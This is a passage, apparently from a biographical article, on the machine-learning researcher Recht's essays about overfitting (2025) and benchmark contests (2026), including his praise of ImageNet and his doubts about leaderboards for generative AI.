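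He has also questioned the textbook account of why overfitting happens. In *Overfitting to theories of overfitting* (2025), he argues that no mathematical law forces a more complex model to become more sensitive to its data as it gets better at fitting complicated patterns. This is compatible with his worry in 2018 that every extra parameter makes overfitting easier, because he was then talking about the settings of a learning algorithm, which researchers adjust by looking at the score, and not about the number of weights in a model.

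By 2026 Recht openly admired benchmark contests. In *Benchmarking Culture* (2026), he credits the ImageNet contest with the adoption of neural networks and applauds machine-learning researchers for being honest about how much competition drives their field. He is more sceptical about generative AI, which he expects people to judge by what they are willing to pay for, and writes that "no leaderboard will help us do that". The essay praises contests on shared data sets but doesn't discuss reinforcement-learning benchmarks. Most of those contests keep some data out of training, while the MuJoCo reinforcement-learning tasks do not.
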